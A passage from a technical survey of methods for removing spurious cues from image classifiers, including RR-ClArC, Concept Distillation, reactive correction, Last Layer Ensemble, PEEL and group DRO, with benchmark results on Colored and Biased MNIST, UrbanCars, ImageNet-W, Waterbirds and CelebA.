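RR-ClArC can also correct a single class by setting the other weights in m to zero. This is useful if a cue is spurious for one class but informative for another. Dreyer and colleagues added the timestamp to ImageNet photographs of tench, a kind of fish. P-ClArC made the network worse at recognising other ImageNet classes such as digital clocks and scoreboards, while RR-ClArC applied only to the tench class left their accuracy largely intact.

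### Taking the direction from a teacher

If every zero in the training set is red, the network may not have a separate direction for red. *Concept Distillation* (Gupta, Saini and Narayanan, 2023) therefore estimates the CAV with the help of DINO, a vision model trained without labels on a large and more varied image collection. DINO is called the teacher, and the network being corrected is the student.

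The method works as follows:

1. Collect 50 to 150 concept images, for instance patches of colour and, for contrast, random shapes.
2. Pass them through both networks and train a small autoencoder to translate the teacher's representations into the student's.
3. Train a linear classifier on the translated representations to separate the two kinds of image, and use its CAV, v.
4. Fine-tune the student on its original loss plus λ times the concept loss.

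The concept loss is

L_C(x) = |cos(∇L(a(x)), v)|,

the absolute cosine of the angle between the CAV and the gradient of a loss L with respect to the representation. It is zero when the two are perpendicular. The absolute value stops the student from learning the opposite bias. RR-ClArC's penalty falls if the whole gradient shrinks, whereas this one depends only on the gradient's direction.

For L, Gupta and colleagues use the average squared distance between an image's representation and K cluster centres for its class, the prototypes:

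L_p(x) = (1/K) Σ ‖a(x) − P_k‖².

The gradient of this formula points from the average of the prototypes towards the image's representation. The concept loss therefore discourages differences along the colour direction within a class, but does not directly penalise colour differences between classes.

Their version of Colored MNIST is a hard test because each digit always has its own colour in training and the test set reverses the colours, for example by replacing red with its complement. With no bias-conflicting images to learn from, information about which feature is colour has to come from the concept images and the teacher. The table shows test accuracy on this dataset and on TextureMNIST, a variant with a texture for each digit.

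| Method | Reversed colours | Random textures |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1% | 11.23% |
| RRR | 0.1% | 11.35% |
| CDEP, which penalises explanations that use colour | 31.0% | 10.18% |
| Concept loss, no teacher | 26.97% | 38.72% |
| Concept loss, teacher | 41.83% | 48.82% |
| Concept loss, teacher and an added penalty on individual explanations | 50.93% | 56.57% |

The teacher adds about 15 points on reversed colours, and the penalty on individual explanations adds another nine. (A separate comparison of the components lists 50.93 percent for the teacher and prototypes, with no mention of that extra penalty.) Even the best network misclassifies almost half of the digits. It also still depends partly on colour, since it scored 46.62 percent with random colours and 38.88 percent when every pixel had its own random colour.

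A test of the CAVs suggests why the teacher helps. Gupta and colleagues estimated a direction for red in each network and measured its cosine similarity with the representations of red patches and red zeros. In the biased student, the cosine was −0.023 for patches and −0.019 for zeros, so the direction did not pick out plain red. The teacher's translated direction had a cosine of 0.287 with the patches and −0.044 with the zeros.

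The teacher has to represent the concept without sharing the bias. When Gupta and colleagues used small teachers trained on coloured digits, the student reached 40.47 percent accuracy with a teacher whose training data was 5 percent biased, and 28.74 percent at 75 percent bias. At 90 percent bias, it reached 23.23 percent, less than without any teacher. Accuracy was similar, at 23.6 percent, with a teacher trained on ordinary greyscale MNIST, because that teacher's training data contained no colour.

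Gupta and colleagues also report the TCAV score, which is the share of images for which moving along the CAV raises a class score. The score for colour fell from 0.52 to 0.21, which they count as an improvement. Dreyer and colleagues instead treat 0.5 as ideal, because the cue then pushes predictions up as often as down. By that standard, the original score of 0.52 means colour had almost no consistent effect on the student, yet the student got nearly every reversed digit wrong. TCAV counts only the sign of each response, not its size, so it is a poor substitute for accuracy on bias-conflicting images.

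The evidence from photographs is weaker. On BFFHQ, the method reached 63 percent, compared with 56.87 for ERM and 61.27 for Lee and colleagues' feature swapping. Gupta and colleagues describe the task as recognising gender with age as the cue, but their ERM score is identical to the one Lee and colleagues reported for recognising age with gender as the cue. The comparison may therefore mix results from two tasks.

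### Correcting only when the artefact is present

P-ClArC changes the representation of every image, including those without the artefact. In *Reactive Model Correction* (2024), Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues tested whether this harms useful features and proposed correcting only the images that need it.

Bareeva and colleagues found that P-ClArC can harm predictions on images without the artefact. The method assumes that such images barely vary along the artefact's CAV, so that projecting it out hardly changes them. They tested this on generated pictures of two kinds of cartoon bird, placing a green box in a third of the class 0 training pictures and relabelling these as class 1. In ResNet-18, class 1 birds activated the green-box CAV even without a box, so projecting it out pushed them towards class 0 and lowered clean accuracy from 98.8 to 40.1 percent. On ISIC photographs, the CAV for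 light reflections also responded to pale skin and white patches, which may matter for the diagnosis.

Their reactive version, R-ClArC, first decides which artefacts to remove from the image. If there are none, the representation stays as it is. Otherwise the method applies

h(a) = a − V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ(a − z),

where the columns of V are the CAVs of the selected artefacts. This extends P-ClArC to several directions at once. Ten digit colours could need up to nine directions, because the averages of ten groups can differ in nine independent ways, and each direction may overlap with shape.

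The decision to apply the correction can depend on the predicted class, on a detector for the artefact or on both. The table shows accuracy on images without artefacts when the decision depends on the detector. In the bird dataset used here, ten background objects served as cues for one of ten classes. The ISIC networks had learned to use plasters, skin markings and reflections in the original photographs as cues.

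| Dataset and network | No correction | Always project | Project when detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 93.3% | 3.6% | 92.6% |
| Birds, VGG-16 | 91.8% | 4.6% | 87.6% |
| Birds, EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6% | 10.7% | 82.9% |
| ISIC, ResNet-18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0% |
| ISIC, VGG-16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 79.2% |
| ISIC, EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 83.5% |

Reactive correction prevents most of the harm to clean images, but it cannot improve the concept activation vector (CAV). In ResNet-18, it raised accuracy on images with the green box from 12.1 to 97.0 percent, while accuracy on clean images stayed at 97.6 percent. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, accuracy on images with the box fell to 3.0 percent.

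It also fails when the detector misses the artefact. Bareeva and colleagues added a reflection to every ISIC test image, so projecting every time was correct. VGG-16's accuracy rose from 20.1 to 56.8 percent with constant projection, but only to 27.6 percent with the detector. Using the predicted class instead of the detector to decide when to project gave 47.7 percent.

On Colored MNIST, a detector would not limit which images are corrected, because every digit has a colour. Reactive correction is better suited to artefacts that are clearly present or absent, such as a plaster or a timestamp.

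### Five corrections with eight exceptions per group

Delzer and Bender compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other corrections in a setting meant to resemble medical research, where images are scarce and the cue is strong. They used five datasets with two classes each:

- **Squares:** decide whether a small red square is dark or bright. The cue is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** recognise a smile. The cue is the opacity of a watermark that the experimenters added to every photograph.
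- **CelebA Blond:** recognise blond hair. The cue is gender.
- **Camelyon17:** detect breast cancer metastases in tissue images from two hospitals. The cue is the hospital's typical colour cast.
- **Follicles:** tell primordial ovarian follicles from growing ones. The cue is their size, although the correct criterion is the layers of cells around them.

The first four datasets each had two versions of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, 98 percent of each class had its usual cue value. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the two cue values, and 98 percent of the other class had the same value. In both versions, the smallest groups had eight training images and two validation images each. Follicles kept its original 1,507 images, and its smallest group had 93 training images.

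Delzer and Bender trained one ResNet-18 by ERM for each dataset version and applied every correction to that network. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC used true bias labels, as did two of the other methods. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrained only the last layer, on a set with groups of equal size. Group DRO retrained the whole network with emphasis on the worst group.

The fifth method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), creates new training images. An image generator alters each image just enough to change the classifier's answer. A human expert then judges whether the true class has changed. If it hasn't, the alteration probably affected only the cue, and CFKD adds the new image to the training set with its original label. In the experiments, a second network trained on balanced data replaced the expert.

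The table gives unbiased accuracy followed by worst-group accuracy, in percent.

| Dataset | No correction | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
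| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
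| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

CFKD has the highest unbiased accuracy in six of the nine rows, and RR-ClArC is usually second. On asymmetric Camelyon17, however, CFKD did not help and lowered worst-group accuracy. Delzer and Bender could not find the cause because the generated tissue images looked plausible to them.

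CFKD also had an advantage, because the network that replaced the expert was trained on balanced data that no other method used. An actual expert would have to judge four altered pictures for every original. Bender helped invent CFKD, so the study is a more independent test of the ClArC methods than of CFKD.

DFR and group DRO, by contrast, were at a disadvantage. In most cases, the original network already classified all 32 of DFR's training images correctly, so there was almost no loss left to learn from. DFR's inventors recommend using images that the network has not seen. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to start from the biased one.

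P-ClArC is the only method that raised both measures in all nine rows, though often by less than RR-ClArC. It collapsed in the experiments of Dreyer and colleagues and of Bareeva and colleagues. The results probably differ because Delzer and Bender searched for the best layer at which to apply the projection and retrained the layers after it, whereas the other two groups did not retrain. Retraining lets the later layers adapt to whatever shape signal remains.

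### Choosing a correction with two validation images

Eight exceptions are too few to estimate a direction well, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a representation has 512 numbers, each with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the cue shifts the average by a distance of 8. With about 400 images for each value of the cue, the signal CAV has a cosine of about 0.98 with the true direction, and the projection leaves about 20% of the cue. With 8 images for one value and 392 for the other, the cosine falls to about 0.70 and the projection leaves about 71%.

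The asymmetric datasets avoid this problem because the evenly split class has 200 training images for each value of the cue. Yet RR-ClArC's gains were not consistently larger on these datasets. On Camelyon17, it gained 26 points in the symmetric version and lost slightly in the asymmetric one, so CAV quality is unlikely to be the only obstacle.

Model selection was a further obstacle. Delzer and Bender chose hyperparameters by unbiased accuracy on the validation set. When a group has only two images, one image changes this score by 12.5 points. A classifier with a 40 percent chance of getting each image right has a 16 percent chance of getting both right. With 20 independent settings like this, the chance that at least one gets both right would be 97 percent. Real settings share the same images and starting network, so the chance is smaller, but it still grows with the number of settings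 tried.

This affected RR-ClArC most. Its best settings varied greatly between datasets, and small changes could produce very different results. The search for λ alone covered eight orders of magnitude. P-ClArC had fewer settings but faced the same difficulty. On asymmetric CelebA Blond, validation accuracy was highest with the projection after the first convolutional layer, but test accuracy was highest with it several layers later. On Follicles, the selected P-ClArC model used a regression-based CAV and scored 76.6 percent, whereas the same settings with a signal CAV would have scored 81.1 percent.

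Delzer and Bender also repeated the experiments without true bias labels, which are rarely available in practice. They instead generated labels with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which computes heatmaps of what the network responds to and groups images with similar heatmaps. On a version of Colored MNIST in which half of the zeros are red and all other digits are white, SpRAy divides the zeros neatly by colour. It produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions of the five datasets, and they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. On CelebA Blond, the clusters often followed the background colour instead of gender. On CelebA Smiling, only 20 percent of the images that SpRAy placed in one of the rare groups belonged there.

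With these labels, RR-ClArC's unbiased accuracy fell from 68.7 to 57.0 percent on CelebA Smiling and from 79.8 to 68.8 percent on Follicles, where it was below that of the uncorrected network. On symmetric Squares, where the labels were almost perfect, it rose from 79.6 to 86.8 percent, and Delzer and Bender attribute this rise to unreliable selection. The search on CelebA Smiling did produce a model about as good as the best one with true labels, but that model ranked twelfth on the validation set, so it was not selected.

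## Several spurious cues at once in Biased MNIST and later datasets

Most of the experiments so far involved one dominant cue, but a photograph can contain many, such as the background, the lighting and nearby objects. In *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021) tested whether debiasing still works when several cues predict the label at once. They built a dataset, Biased MNIST, and compared ERM with seven debiasing methods on it and on two existing datasets. Within each dataset, every method used the same network architecture.

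### Seven cues around one digit

A Biased MNIST image is a 3 × 3 grid with the target digit in one cell and distracting shapes in the others. Seven features are correlated with the digit: its colour, its position, the background colour, the shape of the distractors, their colour, the type of texture and the texture's colour. Each feature has a usual value for each digit. In training, it takes that value with probability 0.7 and otherwise takes one of the nine other values at random. In the test set, all ten values are equally likely, so none of the features helps predict the digit.

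Each cue is much weaker than the colour in Nam and colleagues' dataset, where colour matches the digit in at least 95 percent of training images. But the seven cues are strong together. If they are independent given the digit, at least four of them agree with it in 87 percent of training images. All seven agree in 0.7⁷, or 8.2 percent, and all seven conflict in 0.3⁷, or about 2 in 10,000, which is about 13 images in a training set of 60,000.

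### Eight methods on three datasets

The second dataset is CelebA, again with gender as the cue for blond hair. The third is GQA-OOD, in which a network answers questions about photographs. The score is the mean of the network's accuracy on questions with common answers and its accuracy on questions with rare answers.

Three of the methods have not been described earlier. Group upweighting divides each image's loss by the number of images in its group. RUBi trains a second branch to predict the label from the cue alone and gives less weight to images that this branch classifies correctly. Spectral decoupling needs no bias labels and penalises large network outputs so that the network learns features other than the dominant one. The table gives unbiased accuracy in percent, except for GQA-OOD.

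| Method | Uses bias labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRMv1 | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

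The ranking of methods changes with the dataset. Group DRO scores eight points higher than ERM on CelebA, which has four groups, but almost 15 points lower on Biased MNIST. LfF has the best score on Biased MNIST and the worst on CelebA. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that researchers should focus on methods that don't need bias labels.

The other methods sometimes did better than their averages suggest. For each method that uses bias labels, the Biased MNIST score is the mean of seven experiments, each with labels for a different cue. RUBi scored 49.5 percent, well above ERM, with labels for the distractors' colour, but only 24.0 percent with labels for the digit's colour. The GQA-OOD scores also average over several definitions of a group, some of which are hardly workable.

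The IRMv1 scores are weak evidence about IRM because the experiment used the groups as environments. All images in a group have the same label, so IRMv1 could not compare how a cue relates to the label across environments, which it can do on two-class Colored MNIST.

On CelebA, the methods that improved accuracy on blond people reduced it on everyone else. Group DRO raised accuracy on blond men from 42.8 to 80.0 percent and on blond women from 83.3 to 92.1, but lowered it on non-blond men from 99.3 to 91.2 and on non-blond women from 95.9 to 90.9. Shrestha and colleagues see this as a sign that the methods shift predictions towards one class instead of learning to recognise hair colour better.

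They could not replicate the published CelebA results for LfF. With the original setting of *q* = 0.7 in the generalized cross-entropy, accuracy was 86 percent on the rarest group but low on the others. This resembles the overcorrection that Li and colleagues found on coloured digits. Unbiased accuracy was highest at *q* = 0.1, where the loss is close to ordinary cross-entropy. An image whose correct label has probability 0.1 keeps 79 percent of its cross-entropy gradient at this setting, compared with 20 percent at *q* = 0.7. The best value was 0.5 on Biased MNIST and 0.7 on GQA-OOD, so LfF needs tuning for each dataset.

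### Cues with and without labels

Shrestha and colleagues checked which cues a network relied on by comparing its accuracy on images where a cue had its usual value with its accuracy on the rest. A large gap means strong reliance on that cue. In the experiments shown here, group upweighting and RUBi had labels for the background colour only.

| Cue | Gap, ERM | Gap, group upweighting | Gap, RUBi | Gap, LfF |
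|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour (labelled) | 31.2 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| Digit colour | 35.9 | 37.3 | 34.2 | 28.4 |
| Digit position | 6.7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 7.5 |
| Distractor shape | 30.0 | 35.6 | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Distractor colour | 29.5 | 34.5 | 32.9 | 19.5 |
| Texture type | 30.3 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 21.4 |
| Texture colour | 25.5 | 29.2 | 27.7 | 20.5 |
| Unbiased accuracy | 42.0 | 39.0 | 47.9 | 56.6 |

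Both methods that use labels nearly closed the gap for the background but left most of the other gaps slightly wider than under ERM. LfF narrowed every gap except the small one for position, but the six it narrowed all stayed at 15 points or more.

The gap for position is small under every method, although position predicts the digit as reliably as the other cues do. Shrestha and colleagues suspected that convolutional networks cannot easily use position because they apply the same filters everywhere in the image, so they added CoordConv layers, which give the network the coordinates of each pixel. The gap for position grew from 2.2–8.7 points to 11.1–25.6 points, depending on the method. Whether a correlation in the data does harm therefore also depends on the network, since a more capable architecture can use a cue that a simpler one ignored.

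Correcting for a cue that the network hardly uses can also reduce accuracy. Group upweighting with position labels reached 21.4 percent unbiased accuracy, about half of ERM's.

### More labels and many more groups

Shrestha and colleagues tested whether more labels would solve the problem of unlabelled cues. They labelled the cues one after another, starting with distractor shape and texture type, until the methods had labels for all seven. The baseline is again ERM's 42.0 percent.

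| Labelled cues | Group upweighting | Group DRO | RUBi | Learning Not to Learn | IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.5% | 25.2% | 34.5% | 44.1% | 38.3% |
| 2 | 16.1% | 17.4% | 27.9% | 10.0% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 12.6% | 18.4% | 11.0% | 10.2% | 24.9% |
| 4 | 30.1% | 19.9% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| 5 | 38.8% | 21.9% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 28.4% |
| 6 | 43.2% | 19.7% | 9.9% | 10.4% | 24.8% |
| 7 | 44.0% | 16.6% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 21.8% |

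RUBi and Learning Not to Learn drop to random guessing, and group DRO ends at 16.6 percent. According to the study's main text, every method that uses bias labels stays below ERM. However, group upweighting slightly exceeds ERM with six or seven labelled cues.

One difficulty is the number of groups. With ten digits and ten values per cue, one labelled cue makes 100 groups and seven make 100 million. (The study counts ten million, which leaves out the digit.) With seven cues, nearly all the groups are empty, and most of the others contain one or two images.

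This may explain why group upweighting recovers. With one labelled cue, the weights make all 100 groups count equally, so the cue matches the digit in only 10 percent of the weighted data. With seven, an image that conflicts on three or more cues is usually alone in its group, so dividing its weight by the group's size changes nothing. For 60,000 images with independent cues, the share of the weighted data in which a given cue matches the digit falls only from 70 to about 59 percent. The method is then close to ERM again. Its gap for the background colour, 29.1 points, is also almost as large as ERM's.

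On GQA-OOD, Shrestha and colleagues defined the groups in four ways. With two groups, common and rare answers, IRMv1 scored 47.2 percent and group DRO 46.9 percent, both above ERM. With 133,328 groups, one for each combination of answer type and main concept in the question, IRMv1 scored 33.8 percent and group DRO 19.4 percent. The number of groups is not the only factor, since group DRO scored 28.6 percent with 1,833 groups based on the answer but 10.8 percent with 115 groups based on the answer type.

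### The mix of images in the tuning set

A researcher who does not know the test conditions cannot be sure which images to tune on. Shrestha and colleagues studied this with an adjustable score,

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α,

where p_g is the share of images in group g and Acc_g is the accuracy on that group. At α = 0 every group counts equally, and at α = 1 the groups count as in the training data. Negative values favour rare groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias.

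Whether debiasing appears to help can depend on α. Blond men make up 0.86 percent of CelebA's training images, so at α = 1 group DRO's 37-point gain on them would add only 0.3 points to the score. Non-blond men are about 50 times as common, and the eight-point loss on them would subtract about 3.5 points.

For each method, the researchers trained nine networks with different learning rates and weight decays and selected one at each of seven values of α from −1 to 2. On CelebA, accuracy on blond men varied most for group upweighting, group DRO and RUBi, three of the methods that had improved on ERM, and least for Learning Not to Learn and IRMv1, which had not improved on it. On Biased MNIST, nearly every method worked best with the same learning rate and weight decay and did much worse with any others.

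### Two cues in photographs of cars

A method that suppresses one cue may leave the network more dependent on another, as LfF did on Multi-Color MNIST. Li and colleagues also tested EIIL on this dataset. EIIL divides the training images into environments that make IRM's penalty as large as possible, then applies IRM. It reduced reliance on the left colour without increasing reliance on the right. When only the right colour matched the digit, its accuracy was 70.8 percent, far above ERM's, and when only the left colour matched, its accuracy equalled ERM's. Its unbiased accuracy of 69.7 percent was close to DebiAN's, but when neither colour matched, it classified only 10.9 percent of images correctly.

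In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) looked for the same problem in more realistic pictures. Their UrbanCars dataset consists of composite photographs with a car in the centre of a background and an object to its right. The classifier must distinguish urban cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Urban cars usually appear with urban backgrounds and objects, such as an alley and a fireplug, and country cars with rural ones, such as a forest road and a cow. The background and object each match the car in 95 percent of training images, independently of each other. Both therefore conflict with the car in 0.25 percent of the images, or about 20 of the 8,000 reported in the paper's supplement.

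Li, Evtimov and colleagues report the drop in accuracy on each type of exception. The table shows accuracies calculated from these drops, because a method that does badly everywhere can have a small drop. Subsampling discards images until all groups are the same size.

| Method | Labelled cues | Mix as in training | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
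| ERM | None | 97.6% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 28.4% |
| Group DRO | Both | 91.6% | 80.7% | 88.0% | 75.2% |
| Group DRO | Background | 96.0% | 91.8% | 69.1% | 39.5% |
| Group DRO | Object | 95.7% | 64.3% | 95.2% | 40.8% |
| Subsampling | Both | 71.1% | 66.4% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Subsampling | Background | 92.6% | 93.9% | 56.2% | 56.8% |
| Subsampling | Object | 93.1% | 32.9% | 95.6% | 30.7% |
| LfF | None | 97.2% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 34.0% |
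| EIIL, after 1 epoch | None | 95.5% | 91.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% |
| EIIL, after 2 epochs | None | 95.5% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 45.9% |
| DebiAN | None | 98.0% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 29.0% |
| Last Layer Ensemble | None | 96.7% | 94.6% | 94.0% | 90.8% |

When group DRO and subsampling use labels for only one cue, they improve accuracy on exceptions to that cue but reduce it on exceptions to the other. Using labels for both cues avoids this reduction, but subsampling then keeps only about 80 images, which explains its low overall accuracy.

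Timing is a problem for the methods without labels. After one epoch, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6 percent of balanced validation images and the object in 60.6 percent. After two epochs, both figures were about 71 percent. EIIL infers its environments from a briefly trained ERM network, so training that network for one epoch exposes mainly the background, while a second epoch exposes more of the object. DebiAN keeps searching for biases throughout training and did well on Multi-Color MNIST, but here it barely differs from ERM.

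### A watermark that nobody planted

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also found a spurious cue in ImageNet. Many training images of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, probably because carton factories published the photographs. To measure its effect, the researchers added a similar transparent watermark to every validation image, creating ImageNet-W. The overall accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, fell from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

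The effect was smaller in larger models of the time but did not disappear. Versions of CLIP, which learns from web pictures and their captions, gained 12 to 16 points on cartons without training on ImageNet. LAION, one of the web collections used to train CLIP, also contains cartons with watermarks.

ImageNet classifiers rely on texture and background as well as the watermark, so the researchers tested whether reducing one of these cues strengthened another. Retraining only the last layer of ResNet-50 on images with altered textures narrowed the texture gaps, but the watermark's boost to carton accuracy rose from 30 to 36 points and the background gap widened from 5.19 to 5.66 points. Both increases are much smaller than those on UrbanCars. ImageNet has 50 validation images per class, so the six-point rise on cartons corresponds to three images.

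### One last layer for each cue

The remedy that Li, Evtimov and colleagues propose, Last Layer Ensemble, needs a list of the cues but no label for each image. It works as follows:

1. For each cue, choose an alteration that changes it, such as replacing the background or adding a watermark.
2. Train a separate last layer on each type of altered image and one on the unaltered images. All of them share the same feature extractor.
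3. Train another layer to recognise which alteration an image has.
4. At test time, use the output of this layer to decide how much weight each last layer gets.

The separate layers prevent an alteration meant for one cue from interfering with the correction of another. Changing the texture, for example, can make a watermark stand out more. On ImageNet, the method reduced the accuracy drop caused by the watermark from 25.4 to 6.2 points, the watermark's boost to the carton class from 30 to 10 points and the background gap from 5.19 to 3.82. Without the layer that recognises alterations, the watermark caused a drop of 17.8 points.

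The high UrbanCars scores depend on knowing both cues, because the alterations swap exactly the backgrounds and objects that the researchers planted. A third cue would need its own alteration. The 2024 survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that such tests can confirm that a model avoids known cues, but not that it has learned meaningful features instead.

### Lost support or greater reliance

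Lower accuracy on exceptions to one cue does not necessarily mean that the network relies on that cue more. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) shows this with a linear model of two classes and independent cues. A cue or core feature that matches the label with probability ρ contributes evidence of strength ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). The classifier is right if the total evidence for the correct label exceeds the total evidence against it.

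For example, suppose the core feature is right in 90 percent of images, which gives it a strength of 2.20, and background and object each match in 95 percent, which gives each a strength of 2.94. The table shows the total before training removes the background's influence and the total afterward.

| Image | All features used | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Only object conflicts | 2.20 + 2.94 − 2.94 = 2.20 (right) | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 (wrong) |
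| Both conflict | 2.20 − 2.94 − 2.94 = −3.68 (wrong) | 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74 (wrong) |

The object's strength is the same in both columns. The classifier starts to fail on images where the object is misleading because the background no longer cancels the object's effect. In this model, removing a cue can reduce accuracy on some groups but never on the worst one. It is also unnecessary to remove every cue, provided the core feature outweighs those that remain.

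The UrbanCars results fit this pattern. Group DRO with background labels did worse than ERM when only the object conflicted with the label, but better when both the object and the background did. If the background no longer affects predictions, accuracy on images with a conflicting object should also be the same whichever background they have. Subsampling by background gave 56.2 and 56.8 percent in these two cases. The results do not rule out that the classifier came to rely somewhat more on the object, because subsampling also reduced the training set to about 800 images.

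Alavi tested the rule on photographs of cats and dogs with four planted cues, each matching the label in 95 percent of training images. ERM scored 99.2 percent on similar test images and 0.0 percent in the worst group. Randomising all four cues in training raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9 percent, close to the roughly 73 percent achievable from the animals alone. When one more cue was randomised, 97.6 percent of the significant changes in group accuracy were in the predicted direction. With eight cues, randomising four lowered accuracy by 42.4 points on images where only some of the other four conflicted with the label. Changing one cue at a time and checking whether the prediction changed was also an unreliable way to detect the eight cues, because the other seven outweighed the one changed. This test found none of the cues in three of five runs, whereas measuring the change in the network's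 output found all eight.

Alavi's method, PEEL, uses the more sensitive test. It proposes changes to the images, keeps those that affect the network's output without altering the object, and retrains the network on the changed images. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 94.1 percent, compared with 20.0 for ERM, 80.5 for group DRO and 86.9 for deep feature reweighting (DFR). Comparisons between studies need caution, because Li, Evtimov and colleagues' results imply an accuracy of 44.5 percent for DFR when both cues conflict.

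PEEL's high score required exact replacements of the backgrounds and objects, which are possible because UrbanCars images are composites. When an image generator made the changes instead, worst-group accuracy averaged 72.0 percent over three runs, with a range of 64.8 to 76.8. The generator rarely damaged the main object in Alavi's experiments, but only 14 to 43 percent of the changes that passed an automatic check replaced the background with one of the other type.

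## Waterbirds, CelebA and the disagreement between benchmarks

UrbanCars, with its cars pasted onto backgrounds, follows the design of Waterbirds, an older dataset of birds. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds and the hair-colour task on CelebA, which became two of the most common benchmarks for spurious cues in photographs.

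### Birds on backgrounds and the colour of hair

In Waterbirds, the classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a water background (ocean or lake) or a land background (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95 percent of the birds in each class appear on the matching background.

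| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The tuning and test sets instead split each class evenly between the two backgrounds. If the 1,199-image tuning set had the same bias as the training set, it would contain only about 14 waterbirds on land, too few to measure accuracy well. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier with a skewed tuning set, which is the usual situation in practice.

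CelebA's correlation between gender and blond hair comes from the photographs themselves. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men. About 94 percent of the blond people are women, but the rest of the people are split almost evenly between women and men. A rule that called every woman blond and every man not blond would therefore be right for only about 55 percent of the images, while calling nobody blond would be right for 85 percent. Gender can still improve a classifier's accuracy if the classifier requires stronger evidence of blond hair when the person is a man, because about 24 percent of the women are blond and only 2 percent of the men.

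Blond men are therefore at a disadvantage both because of their gender and because they belong to the rarer class. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) distinguish spurious correlations from rare classes, rare cue values and cue values that are missing from training. They classify CelebA as having a spurious correlation and a rare class, and Waterbirds as having both of these and a rare cue value. A method could thus gain on either dataset just by handling rare classes better, which is what Shrestha and colleagues suspected on CelebA.

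### Reweighting and group DRO

When bias labels are available, the simplest remedy is group upweighting. On Waterbirds, it makes one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land. Sagawa and colleagues got the same effect by sampling equally often from every group.

Equal weights do not guarantee equal accuracy, since some groups are harder than others. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) therefore minimises the loss of whichever group is worst:

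min over θ of max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) in group g],

where θ stands for the network's weights. In practice, it adjusts the importance of the groups during training:

1. Give each group g a weight q_g, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Draw an image from one of the groups and compute its loss.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size, and rescale the weights so that they again add up to 1.
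4. Update the network with the image's gradient multiplied by its group's weight.

Group DRO counts a group's losses more heavily when they are high, until the network improves on that group. But a large network can fit every training image, including all 56 waterbirds on land, and then no group has a high loss. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO needs a strong penalty on large network weights, very short training, or another way to prevent this perfect fit. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in percent for ResNet-50.

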